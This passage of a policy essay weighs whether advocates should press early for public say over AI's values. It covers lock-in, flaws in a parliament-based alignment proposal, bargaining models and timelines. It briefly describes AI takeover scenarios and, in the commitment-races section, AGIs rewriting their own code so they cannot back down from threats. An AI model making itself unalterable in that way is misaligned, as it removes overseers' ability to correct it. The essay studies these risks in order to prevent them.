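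MacAskill's most useful point for advocates is that lock-in doesn't require permanent control at the start. A government that can secure itself for 10 years may use them to find ways to last another 20, and then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The argument works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one stage to the next. If rulers face a 10 percent risk in every stage, they have about a 48 percent chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years, and they will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves at each stage, they have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Past rulers seldom managed anything like that, and MacAskill's case depends on AI making it possible.

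A modest promise about AI's values could become much harder to reverse than its wording suggests. MacAskill suggests that the world might begin by agreeing to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead to more thorough lock-in that nobody planned. He thinks the American founders may already have started a similar process, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces.

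### The case for waiting

The long reflection assumes that people will go on learning about morality, and a commitment made today would leave out what they learn later. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. MacAskill cites a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works like that, people who designed their successors to share their values could stop it, and delaying a commitment would then be no use.

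MacAskill expects the people making decisions during the transition to have far more capable AI advisers than anyone has now. He also expects them to know facts that today's campaigners have to guess, such as whether AI systems have come to own property or whether one country is far ahead.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". He worries that early rules will shape the industry in ways that nobody can easily undo, even though he gives superintelligence an 80 to 90 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, might spread power that would otherwise collect in a few companies, so a rule that crushed it could create the imbalance of power it was meant to prevent. Ball also allows that open-source AI may turn out to be a terrible idea.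 He thinks nobody knows yet whether it will, or whether AI companies will end up resembling electricity utilities or Standard Oil.

Ball does support rules that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. He opposed California's AI bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after seeing what newer models could do. A duty to consult the public before permanent decisions might pass his test, but a detailed constitution for an assembly probably wouldn't. His view that democratic government should react to problems instead of anticipating them assumes that it will still be able to react. He thinks an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem, but by the time one existed, a government might struggle to restrain it.

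Russia's privatization in the 1990s shows how people can lose a right before they understand it. In Forethought's account, the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Even a family that knows its voucher will be valuable may sell it if it needs food this week.

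The vouchers are much stronger evidence against giving up a claim early than against demanding one. People who had just lost their jobs might accept a monthly payment in exchange for leaving AI's values to the companies. That would repeat the voucher sale, and there would be no later market in which to buy the right back. A right to take part in deliberation is safer if nobody can sell it, which is how most democracies treat the vote.

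### A flaw that stayed hidden for years

An example from AI alignment shows how hard it can be to tell that a proposal is dangerous. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes having a superintelligence do what people would want if they knew and understood more. People would still disagree to some extent, so the plan needs a way to settle disputes. The most recently published version uses a method from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates negotiate in an imaginary parliament. A delegate can use most of its influence on the issue it cares about most, so a small minority that cared deeply about animals could protect them from a majority that hardly minded either way.

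As in any bargain, the result depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original proposal, each delegate would then have some chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg identified the effect of this rule when some delegates sincerely want others to suffer.

Arbital carries a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, which gives the figures. Suppose that 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Count a good future as 1 and an empty one as 0, and assume, generously, that any of the other 99 percent would use the dictatorship to give everyone a good future. To an ordinary person, the lottery is then worth

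0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The lottery is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary delegates would accept a deal that gave the cruel 1 percent every resource in the universe, as long as it spared them the lottery. If the hell were 1,000 times as bad, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and they would accept a lot of suffering to avoid it. The people who would do the most harm get the most influence, because they would carry out their threat.

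Bostrom first used his rule to help one person decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. It was harmless there because few people give any weight to a theory that demands suffering for the followers of other theories. Among billions of people, however, some will want to hurt others. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, the flaw went unnoticed for many years in a fairly prominent proposal, and a different AI proposal from 2023 has a related problem.

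Yudkowsky agreed with the criticism. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build the system. Arbital's warning was in place by August 2023, and nobody had tried to build the AI, so the mistake hurt no one. If a superintelligence had already been running on the same rule, people might have been unable to correct the mistake. This is a strong reason against giving any autonomous AI a permanent goal soon, but a weaker reason against promises that people carry out themselves, because people can stop when a procedure produces something monstrous.

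### Why waiting is not neutral

Cederborg wants people to look for such flaws now, because he doubts that holders who win extra time will use it well. He therefore does not conclude that everyone can safely put the question off.

Suppose an obedient AI has shut down every competing project. Its owners could then reflect for centuries, but they may still feel pressure from one another to act quickly, which Cederborg calls internal time pressure. If a coalition of governments must agree before launching a permanent, autonomous AI, and one member is about to lose an election, the others may fear that its successor will block the launch forever. So they may launch now, with whatever goal looks best. A leader whose term is ending may also want to launch early so that he can make the decision himself.

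Ordinary voters could face the same temptation. For example, launching might require the support of two thirds of a global electorate, and 70 percent might favor a particular goal for AI. If their share fell by one percentage point a year, they would lose the ability to launch in less than four years, regardless of how much extra time the obedient AI provided. They might sincerely believe that a hasty launch is less risky than letting their opponents decide.

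In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg describes a stranger case in which a team of researchers enhances its own intelligence in stages, uploads itself into computers and has unlimited time to think. The most recently enhanced members discover that the process has changed their values. The others could vote to exclude them if they found out, so the changed members have a strong reason to push for an immediate launch. They are also the smartest on the team and probably the most persuasive. Cederborg points out that building an AI to a specification takes different skills from finding faults in the specification, just as putting a man on the moon takes different skills from predicting what moon landings will do to society.

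Cederborg offers this elaborate scenario to show that waiting can fail, but he doesn't estimate how often it would. One reader of his earlier essay thought governments and armed forces would be extremely reluctant to hand irreversible power to any AI, even one that shared their values, and guessed that a pause of about ten years might be feasible. If that is right, internal rivalry could just as easily block a launch as hasten one. The case of the shrinking majority is more convincing than that of the enhanced researchers, because politicians already rush decisions through before an election they expect to lose.

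Cederborg's other objection is that AI assistants will introduce value choices before the deliberation starts. To help humanity achieve "what we want", an AI needs some rule for handling disagreement, including disagreement about how to handle disagreement, because otherwise "we" has no definite meaning. An AI that reliably shuts down every dangerous project likewise needs a working definition of "dangerous". Developers also train current systems to respect certain moral ideas, and these systems already influence what users think. As assistants do more for people, developers will have made more of these choices for them in advance.

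Weaker assistants would have fewer value choices built into them, but he judged in 2024 that they would also be little help with long, conceptual work. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his judgment about usefulness is out of date. The concern about hidden choices has become more pressing, because people will be tempted to leave more of the work to a capable assistant. Anyone who puts off a commitment in the hope of better AI advice is therefore relying on value choices that the AI's makers have already made.

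### Can people think while their AIs compete?

Paul Christiano has proposed a way to make waiting safer by separating deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who haven't worked out what they ultimately want. Agreeing to stop competing while they think would require them to halt military rivalry and any economic growth that might give one an advantage. Instead, each could have an AI earn money, build defenses and keep its owner safe. Once Alice and Bob had taken the time to decide what they valued, they would tell their AIs how to use what they had gained. Their conclusions would then depend less on who had been winning.

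Christiano himself sees several weaknesses in the plan. Alice and Bob learn by talking to each other, but Bob's AI could use those conversations to manipulate Alice. Deliberation also includes bargaining, which reflects the balance of power at the time it happens. If Alice and Bob talk slowly while their AIs advance quickly, either Alice or Bob may become dominant before they agree, and they will have lost the chance to make terms while neither knew who would win. The plan also protects only people who have a capable AI and resources for it to defend. A union or a church with neither would depend on whatever terms the people who had them allowed.

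Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, questions whether people deliberate well when nothing forces them to. He thinks today's standards of argument came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread by conquest, or because other societies copied them to avoid losing. People also hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty and intelligence, so opinions can drift like fashions in clothing. Without competition, there might be nothing to correct that drift. Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily eliminate more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 percent from avoidable failures and another 10 percent from harder ones. Neither had much evidence, and Dai said he could point to worrying recent backsliding but had no direct proof that it would be permanent.

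Christiano thought the avoidable losses would come mainly from people locking in a poor view, rather than from thinking badly for a while. He was therefore inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, even where people wanted to make them. This is the most direct support in their discussion for treating premature commitments as a separate danger. He also thought a global democracy might be as prone to them as a dictatorship.

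Dai later argued with MacAskill about whether AI could do the philosophy. Dai thinks some problems may need a pause of several decades, such as working out which AI systems are conscious or defending people against superhuman persuasion. MacAskill replied that even a little extra time is very valuable. If the value of time grows with its logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount, so extending six months to a year achieves as much as extending one decade to two, and the shorter extension is far easier to arrange.

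Dai answered that people might need to solve several problems. Suppose the chance of solving a single problem after *t* years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *t*/10). That chance is 50 percent at the start, 75 percent after ten years and 87.5 percent after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If there are four such problems and all must be solved, the chance of complete success rises from 6 percent to 32 and then to 59, with the second decade adding slightly more than the first. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether solving some of the problems is worth much if others remain.

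MacAskill also wanted developers to train AI for philosophical work, so that it could help months earlier. Dai objected that people can judge progress in philosophy only by their own reactions to an argument, and that it might be easier for an AI to produce arguments that please its judges than correct ones. Researchers who use one AI to grade another already have this problem. Another participant suggested that a good AI might still reason better about ethics than the political leaders who would otherwise decide. Both could be right, because an AI's moral advice may be better than a president's even if no one has a good way to tell.

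### Does a promise about process escape the problem?

A value-deliberation commitment seems safer than a commitment to particular values, because it leaves open which values to adopt. But any process needs rules for who takes part and how disputes end, and the fault in coherent extrapolated volition was its rule for ending disputes. A bad procedure can lead to terrible values that nobody deliberately chose.

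Deciding who takes part is a choice about values. If every country has one vote, governments representing a small fraction of the world's people can outvote the rest. If votes are proportional to population, India and China together have about a third of them. People would also have to decide whether anyone speaks for animals, future generations or AI systems. Those left out at the start may have no way to object later.

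Rules for ending disputes favor different people too.

| How the process ends a dispute | Who gains extra influence |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Any united majority, even one that hardly cares |
| Unanimous consent, with no change otherwise | Whoever likes the present arrangements |
| Bargaining, with a random dictator if talks fail | Whoever would do the most harm as dictator |
| Bargaining, with a return to existing power if talks fail | The AI holder |

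*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* explains why majority voting may be less safe than its familiarity suggests. Suppose 51 percent of people would mildly prefer to see the other 49 percent suffer as much as possible. An AI that always carried out the majority's first choice would inflict that suffering. Human governments do oppress minorities, but none can suddenly crush half its population without risk or losses, because soldiers refuse, businesses fail and people fight back. Voting has worked tolerably well partly because carrying out the result takes so many people, and a capable AI could remove that safeguard.

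Committing to a process can be premature, though usually less so than committing to a list of values. People can look for problems in a voting rule without first settling what is good, as Cederborg did, and they already know of some flaws. The danger also depends on what happens after the vote. If an assembly's decisions pass through courts and elected governments, people can discover a mistake and reverse it. They may be unable to reverse it if an autonomous AI permanently carries out the assembly's first decision.

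In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting with commitments short enough that people need not understand them fully. Viatopia is his word for a society that is on track for a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Once human-level AI exists, the leading country could pause development for a month, and extend the pause if that proved too short. Or it could invite every country to a one-month constitutional convention, which might adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then meet again. Deliberation would last as long as participants saw a need for it.

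One commenter objected that gradual lock-in would also look like a constitution adopted for a month, then a year, then longer. MacAskill had described how a government can turn 10 years of power into 20, and the convention could do the same. The commenter also saw no clear reason why participants would keep choosing more reflection. A ruler who extends his power knows what he wants, whereas a convention's members may change their minds about the convention itself. Another commenter feared that people who favor rapid progress would oppose a one-month pause because they would see it as the first step towards an endless one. Short terms keep early mistakes small, but they do not determine who benefits from each extension.

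### Clauses that limit the damage

The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth, and Forethought thinks being able to review the terms later may have made the treaty possible. AI holders and advocates are similarly unsure what they would be giving up, so setting a date to reconsider the terms might make both more willing to sign.

But the stronger side sets the terms of a later review. A holder that accepted an assembly when it signed can let the promise lapse if it has automated most work and enforcement by the expiry date. Forethought adds that both sides may spend the agreement's last years racing for a stronger position, which could break the agreement early.

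Whether a commitment continues by default matters more than when it comes up for renewal. If it ends unless both sides renew it, the holder can get out of it by waiting. If it continues unless both sides agree to change it, the holder needs the advocates' consent, at least while somebody can enforce it. Advocates would prefer the second rule, but it also preserves their mistakes. They could ask for a rule that lets a court repair a faulty voting procedure or admit an excluded group, but prevents anyone from abolishing the public's role without the public's agreement.

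Voiding rules let someone cancel a bad agreement. Courts release people from contracts that they signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but poor judgment alone is rarely enough. Forethought suggests wider grounds. For example, a clause could cancel the deal if a future AI model that the parties had agreed on finds that they reasoned badly when they made it. The model would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck, or everyone who lost out would ask to be released. The holder might also control the model.

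Cancelling also affects the two sides unequally. In an ordinary sale, the buyer returns the goods and the seller returns the money. If a court cancels a value-deliberation commitment after ten years, the holder regains its freedom to decide alone, but the advocates do not regain the ability to strike that won them the promise. For them, a useful voiding clause would replace a faulty process with one the parties had already chosen.

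A cap limits how much an early agreement can cover. Forethought's example is a rule that no one may commit more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. If an early agreement has a one in three chance of wasting everything it covers, the cap reduces the expected loss from about 33 percent of the whole to about 3 percent. For AI values, an assembly could decide how AI should use a tenth of the resources in space, and people would leave the rest alone until they understood more. That works only if the cap also binds whoever controls the AI, who would otherwise control the other nine tenths in the meantime.

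Caps also fail when the capped share of resources can do far more harm per unit than the rest does good. Using the figures from the parliament, suppose that people spend nine tenths of the resources on a good future worth 1 per unit, and that somebody uses the last tenth to create a hell worth −100 per unit. The total is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, far worse than an empty universe. Forethought therefore suggests restricting how people may use what they gain, for example by banning the building of weapons or uses that others regard as grave wrongs.

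Bans on irreversible acts require the least understanding in advance, and MacAskill's account of lock-in suggests which acts to ban. These could include creating AI constitutions that nobody can amend, building minds that are unable to disagree with their makers, and making permanent claims to other star systems. Such claims may be less remote than they sound, because MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output could power small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. If whoever arrived first could defend what they found, a single launch could permanently settle who owned most of the resources.

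Such a ban could also be mistaken, but people could lift it and would lose mainly time, whereas a launch under the wrong rules might be impossible to call back. The ban still needs someone to judge borderline cases and someone to stop violations, and a holder that controlled both of them could build its fleet under another name.

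## Should advocates press their demands early?

Advocates can ask for a say in AI's values now, while they understand the question poorly, or later, when holders may have less reason to listen. The case for asking now rests on four premises:

1. Advocates are losing leverage over AI holders.
2. A commitment that they win now can last until holders face the decisions it covers.
3. Its terms would be good enough, or people could revise them.
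4. An attempt that fails now does not spoil later ones.

Advocates would lose nothing by waiting if their leverage were not falling. Winning a commitment early would be pointless if it lapsed before anyone needed it, and harmful if its terms were bad and nobody could revise them. If one failed attempt ruined later ones, advocates might do better to wait for a more promising moment.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why people should expect to lose their leverage: "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." He was describing the future, and some kinds of leverage can still grow before then. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. If legislators are now more willing to act on AI, voters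 may have more influence than they had two years ago, even though AI has since taken over some of the work that gave employees influence.

### Rivals gain most before they know who will win

The most exact argument for haste comes from Forethought's example of the United States and China competing for 10,000 units of resources, with 1 left for the loser. A side with probability p of winning would swap the contest for a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds that is 100 each, so a deal to share all 10,000 leaves 9,800 more than it takes to persuade them both. In general:

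gain from a deal = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Gain from a deal, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Even at 99 percent some deal would suit both sides, but the favorite would demand at least 91 percent of everything.

The expected gain from a deal also shrinks with delay, whatever the odds are today. Suppose one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, so the gain from a deal is 84 percent of the total. News over the next year will move that chance to either 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The gain would then be 94 or 60 percent, which averages 77. The average is lower because moving closer to certainty reduces the gain more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

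The weaker side loses by waiting. If the two sides always split the gain from a deal equally, signing now gives the stronger side about 5,790 units and the weaker side 4,210. Waiting a year is worth as much as a guaranteed 6,090 units to the stronger side, which may become stronger still, but only 3,760 to the weaker side. The weaker side can therefore offer the stronger side an extra 400 units to sign today, a deal that is worth more to both than waiting.

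This argument assumes that both sides dislike risk, agree on the odds and have a trusted way to enforce the deal. Forethought considers power-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement and the hardest to achieve.

### What the rivals' uncertainty offers everyone else

A holder is certain to win against a union, a church or a country without an AI industry, so p is 1 and the formula gives no gain to share. Two governments could also take 5,000 units each, which is an ideal deal by this measure even though the rest of the world gets nothing.

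Rivals who don't know which of them will win may still create institutions that outsiders can use. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg argues that judges' power to strike down laws, nominally used on behalf of citizens, insures politicians who expect to lose a future election. He expects courts to be stronger where the politicians who designed them were less sure of their future. Italy's Communists and Socialists opposed a constitutional court while the country was writing its postwar constitution, but championed it once they were in opposition.

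*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, which covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011, found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove countries to adopt constitutional review, but no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms did. This supports the view that self-interest can lead powerful people to accept limits. But most of the politicians who adopted review expected further elections, whereas the winner of a race to build advanced AI might never face another contest.

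AI holders could want the same kind of insurance. Suppose a company values the future at 100 if it decides alone what AI should serve, at 50 if a public process decides, and at 10 if a rival decides alone. It prefers a public process that binds everyone if its own chance of winning is below about 44 percent. Five equally matched companies with these values would all agree, but a company with a 60 percent chance would refuse. If the company instead valued a rival's choice at 45, almost as much as the public's, it would refuse with any chance above about 9 percent. Advocates should therefore expect more interest from holders who deeply distrust one another, such as rival governments, than from companies whose leaders have similar views.

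Even holders who want insurance could leave out the public and set up a board of their own representatives. To get the public included, advocates would have to persuade holders that each of them is safer with a body none of them controls, or use some leverage. Widening a process that holders already want should take less leverage than making them accept one they don't want.

Forethought also describes a kind of deal that doesn't require both parties to be contenders. Suppose there are two possible futures, and Ava and Ben will each own 50 units of resources in either one. Ava believes resources will do 100 times as much good in one future, which has a 10 percent chance of happening, while Ben doesn't mind which future he is rich in. He sells her all his units in the unlikely future for 6 of hers in the likely one. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and the good that Ava expects to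 do nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,040.

Like Ava, advocates care most about the future in which some holder comes to dominate. Voters and local governments also control things that a company wants in every future, such as permits for data centres. A company that thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance of dominating might promise a say in that future in return for permits now. But many company leaders are not like Ben. They may care intensely about the future in which they win, and then the promise is a large concession even if they think that future is unlikely.

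*The Windfall Clause* (2019) also proposes an early commitment, in this case about money. AI firms would pledge a significant part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity, and they would do so before any firm had a serious prospect of earning them. Pledging early costs a firm less on average, because a firm with a 10 percent chance of such profits gives up a tenth as much as a firm that is sure of them. The clause would not give the public a vote.

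### A simple model of pressing now or waiting

The following model comes from no published study and uses assumed numbers. The value of pressing at a given time is

chance of success × chance that the commitment lasts × quality of its terms

Suppose that the chance of success is proportional to leverage, and that better understanding improves the terms by 10 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile only while the terms improve faster than leverage falls, which means leverage must take more than about 7 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.10) to halve.

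| Yearly improvement in terms | Waiting pays only if leverage takes longer than this to halve |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years |
| 10% | 7 years |
| 20% | 4 years |
| 50% | Under 2 years |

If advocates expect strikes and votes to have half as much influence over those who control AI in three years, waiting is justified only if the terms they would demand improve by more than a quarter every year. That seems fast, since philosophers have argued for centuries about which values are right. It is more plausible if AI soon becomes a good adviser on such questions, or if the present proposals are so crude that a year's work would greatly improve them.

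An early promise also has to last longer before it is needed. Suppose a company will make the important decision in eight years, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that it abandons its promise. A promise signed now has a 43 percent chance of being in force at the time of the decision, and one signed in four years has a 66 percent chance. This makes waiting more attractive, so with terms improving by 10 percent a year, leverage would have to halve within about three and a half years to justify pressing now. If the yearly chance of abandonment were 30 percent, which may be realistic for a bare public statement, leverage would have to halve within about a year and a half. The case for pressing early is therefore much stronger for a statute, or for control that a company must share, than for a statement it can withdraw.

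Advocates have more reason to press their demands now if the terms can be revised later. If a later review can adopt half of what people learn each year, waiting gains advocates only the other half, and is worthwhile only if their leverage takes about 15 years or more to halve. If the review could adopt all of it, and whoever controls the AI could not use the review to weaken the promise, there would be no reason to wait for better terms.

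All this assumes that the terms do some good. Suppose an assembly with a badly designed voting rule has a 70 percent chance of producing an outcome worth 1 and a 30 percent chance of producing one worth −3. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it would be better if the advocates failed, and falling leverage gives them no reason to hurry. If four years of study cut the chance of the bad outcome to 10 percent, the expected value would rise to 0.6. But a safeguard that let people stop the bad outcome early, reducing its harm from −3 to −0.5, would raise the expected value to 0.55 today. Advocates who fear their own mistakes may therefore gain nearly as much by adding such a safeguard as by waiting four years.

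The model also assumes that leverage declines smoothly. Leverage could instead stay at full strength until a new AI system ends it overnight, at a date nobody knows. If terms improve by 10 percent a year, waiting another year is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing all leverage during that year is below about 9 percent. On average this resembles the gradual case, but advocates who can see a decline can change their plans as it happens. Before a sudden loss, each year that leverage holds seems to confirm that waiting was right, and advocates learn otherwise only when it is too late to change course.

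Campaigns also take time, so if advocates need three years to get a law passed, they have to start three years before the risk becomes unacceptable.

The comparison so far is between single attempts, but advocates can often try again. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of success now and a 10 percent chance in seven years, when the terms will be almost twice as good. If success now counts as 1, the expected value is 0.20 for trying only now, about 0.195 for trying only later, and about 0.36 for trying now and again later if the first attempt fails. Even if an early failure halved the later chance of success, trying twice would still be worth about 0.28. The decision therefore depends more on how much a failed attempt would damage the next one than on exactly how fast leverage falls.

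### Would a failed campaign damage the next one?

A failed campaign can show those who control advanced AI how little they have to fear. Before a strike, a company has to guess how many of its engineers would join. If the union calls one and only three in ten walk out, the company will take the next threat less seriously. Mistaken forecasts can also hurt advocates' credibility. If advocates announce that workers will lose their leverage by 2028 and strikes still work in 2030, few people may listen to them.

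AI policy offers some evidence on the other side. Lehane endorsed four California bills on behalf of OpenAI and admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before. He wrote that it reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The earlier pressure had evidently not made OpenAI a permanent opponent. Supporters also had the bills drafted when the company changed its mind.

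This doesn't show that early pressure persuaded OpenAI, since Lehane credits the technology. The bills would also require much less than a commitment to deliberate about values. They cover independent safety assessors, AI auditors, protections for children who use chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. None gives outsiders a vote on what AI should serve, and a company might fight much harder against a bill that did.

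Advocates can reduce the danger by not making threats they can't carry out. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen 2026) describes "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organized in July 2026 and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed. Because such a statement threatens nothing, it can't fail as a strike can, but it also can't compel anyone to act. As a step between a statement and a strike, advocates could ask for something small enough to win, such as published figures on how much of a company's research AI does. Those figures would also help them judge when to ask for more.

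### Who would be at an early negotiation?

A bargain made today would reflect who has power today. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* discusses a plan under which AGI companies would sell shares to the public. One commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, and by then the company was planning a round at $170 billion. The commenter objected that the plan seems to legitimize extra influence for founders and early investors. People will find it harder to challenge a settlement they agreed to than wealth they were never asked to approve.

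A commitment about process could have the same fault. Negotiations in the next year or two would probably include American unions, large churches and governments with chip factories, but probably not garment workers in Bangladesh, who have almost nothing to withhold from an AI company. Rules written without those workers might give their votes less weight or give them no vote.

Forethought's partial reply is that people who don't know what position they will hold have a reason to choose terms that are good for everyone. The economist John Harsanyi made this argument in 1955, and the philosopher John Rawls made a related one in 1971, when he asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance". But Forethought concedes that the veil is only partial. A garment worker already knows that she won't win, even though two great powers may not know which of them will.

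Waiting would not help people who are left out of early negotiations. As AI replaces more people, only the few whose contribution its controllers cannot get elsewhere will keep their leverage, so later negotiations would probably include even fewer people. Whoever wins control of advanced AI might be generous enough to include more people later, but nobody can count on that. Advocates could write an early commitment that also gives absent people a say, for example by choosing assembly members by lot from the whole world's population or by letting any group join once it has collected enough signatures. These clauses would reduce the negotiators' own influence, and the negotiators might drop them to get a deal.

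### Are other demands more urgent?

Advocates who spend time and leverage on AI's values have less of both for preventing an AI takeover. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that deals with company leaders are a poor use of effort. If Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, it says, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him, and other companies would carry on. The essay adds that, as of 2025, the executives of the top AI companies did not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. It calls instead for a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence.

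A rule from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) helps compare preventing an AI takeover with improving the futures in which none happens. The value of such an improvement is its size multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose a campaign could either raise that chance by one percentage point or make every future without a takeover 2 percent better. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80 percent, the improvement is worth as much as raising that chance by 1.6 points, so it is the better choice. At 50 percent the two options are equal, and below that preventing a takeover matters more. The urgency of a value-deliberation commitment therefore depends partly on how likely people think a takeover is, and on how much an extra campaigner could reduce that risk or improve the futures without a takeover.

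The essay's distrust of executives is a reason to seek a law rather than a private promise from a company, but it is not a reason to wait. If company leaders won't keep deals, people have even less reason to let them decide later what AI should serve. A halt would also raise the question advocates are asking, because somebody would have to decide when to end it and what AI could then be built to do.

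People who want a halt and people who want a say could therefore often support the same clause. They would still compete if they asked the same legislators for different things, or if a union could strike only once. A halt is a much bigger demand on a company than a consultation. Pressing for one may use up leverage that could have won several smaller demands, but a halt may also preserve leverage by keeping people necessary for longer.

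### Could holders race to commit first?

Pressing for binding promises could lead holders to bind themselves first, on terms they prefer. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and will therefore usually give in to a credible threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. Each driver wants to do this first, before thinking it through, and if they do it at once, both die.

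Fair-minded parties can end up fighting in the same way. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AGIs, here called A and B, that change their own code so that they always punish bullies. A counts a demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while B uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most each side could get. If they have 100 units to divide and A can use at most 60, Nash's solution gives each of them 50, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 37.5 and B 62.5. If A must fight anyone who demands more than 50 and B must fight for its 62.5, they will fight, even though each demand is fair by a respectable standard.

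Kokotajlo calls his claims strong but "weakly held", and he isn't certain the problem is a big one. The problem is worse for AI than for people, because an AI might alter its code so that it cannot back down, which most people can't do. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine that she could have made the threat binding.

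AI holders could enter a race like this by putting their own values into systems that nobody can change. A government might do it so that a rival could never bargain those values away. A company that expects a law on public deliberation next year might do it this year, much as a landowner might cut down an old wood before a protection order arrives. By pressing their demands early, advocates would then have provoked the premature value commitment they wanted to prevent.

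A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that very capable AI will avoid these races by itself. Within days, its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving a more modest hope that the method might keep a small clash from turning into a disaster.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also mentions the option of separating a commitment from a conditional layer that allows renegotiation. For example, A and B could each keep their demands but add that, if the other side has the same clause, each will give up half of the disputed amount. Together they demand 112.5 out of 100, so each gives up 6.25, leaving A with 43.75 and B with 56.25 without a fight. Holders could likewise agree in advance what happens if their promises about AI's values conflict.

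A value-deliberation commitment is also less dangerous than the commitments Kokotajlo describes, because the holder gives up its claim to decide alone. Two holders who make this commitment clash only if they promise different processes. The remaining danger is that a holder fixes its AI's values while negotiations continue. Advocates could therefore ask for a temporary ban on building AI with unchangeable goals before discussing the process. The ban might be easier to win than agreement on a process, and it would protect the later talks if someone could detect violations.

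### Does effort count most if AI comes soon?

Forethought's note on timelines questions whether people should concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives within a year or two, as the case for pressing now can seem to do. The note compares how much a person's effort would achieve, which it calls "leverage", if AI research became fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably achieves most if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. Work to improve the future in other ways, which would include a value-deliberation commitment, probably achieves most if full automation is more than 10 years away.

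One reason is that people are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have longer to prepare, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. Another is that organizations can grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If advocates' organizations grew that fast and their chance of success grew in proportion, growth of 10 percent would make up for leverage that halved every seven years, and growth of 25 percent would make up for leverage that halved every three.

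These are good reasons to plan for several dates, but not to put off asking. Forethought also expects people who work on AI safety to have less influence over AI projects if AI takes longer to arrive. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies. Later the field may be more crowded, governments may run the projects, or the lead may pass to China. Any of these changes would make it harder for people who work on safety to reach the people who decide.

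How soon a group should press its demands depends on what kind of leverage it has. Delay could weaken advocates who rely on personal contacts with AI developers, but a union or a church has few such contacts to lose. If an elected government took over AI development, its voters might gain influence, although people in other countries would not. In that case, delay could strengthen advocates who work through elections.

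The note also warns against relying on its numbers. Two of its researchers separately estimated the chance that people with good enough values will be in power if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, assuming the world has avoided a takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes. One estimated 57 percent and the other 16 percent. They added that they might have ranked the futures differently on another day. Advocates who are equally unsure have one more reason to prefer a law triggered by AI's share of a company's research, since it would work whether the trigger came in 2027 or 2045.
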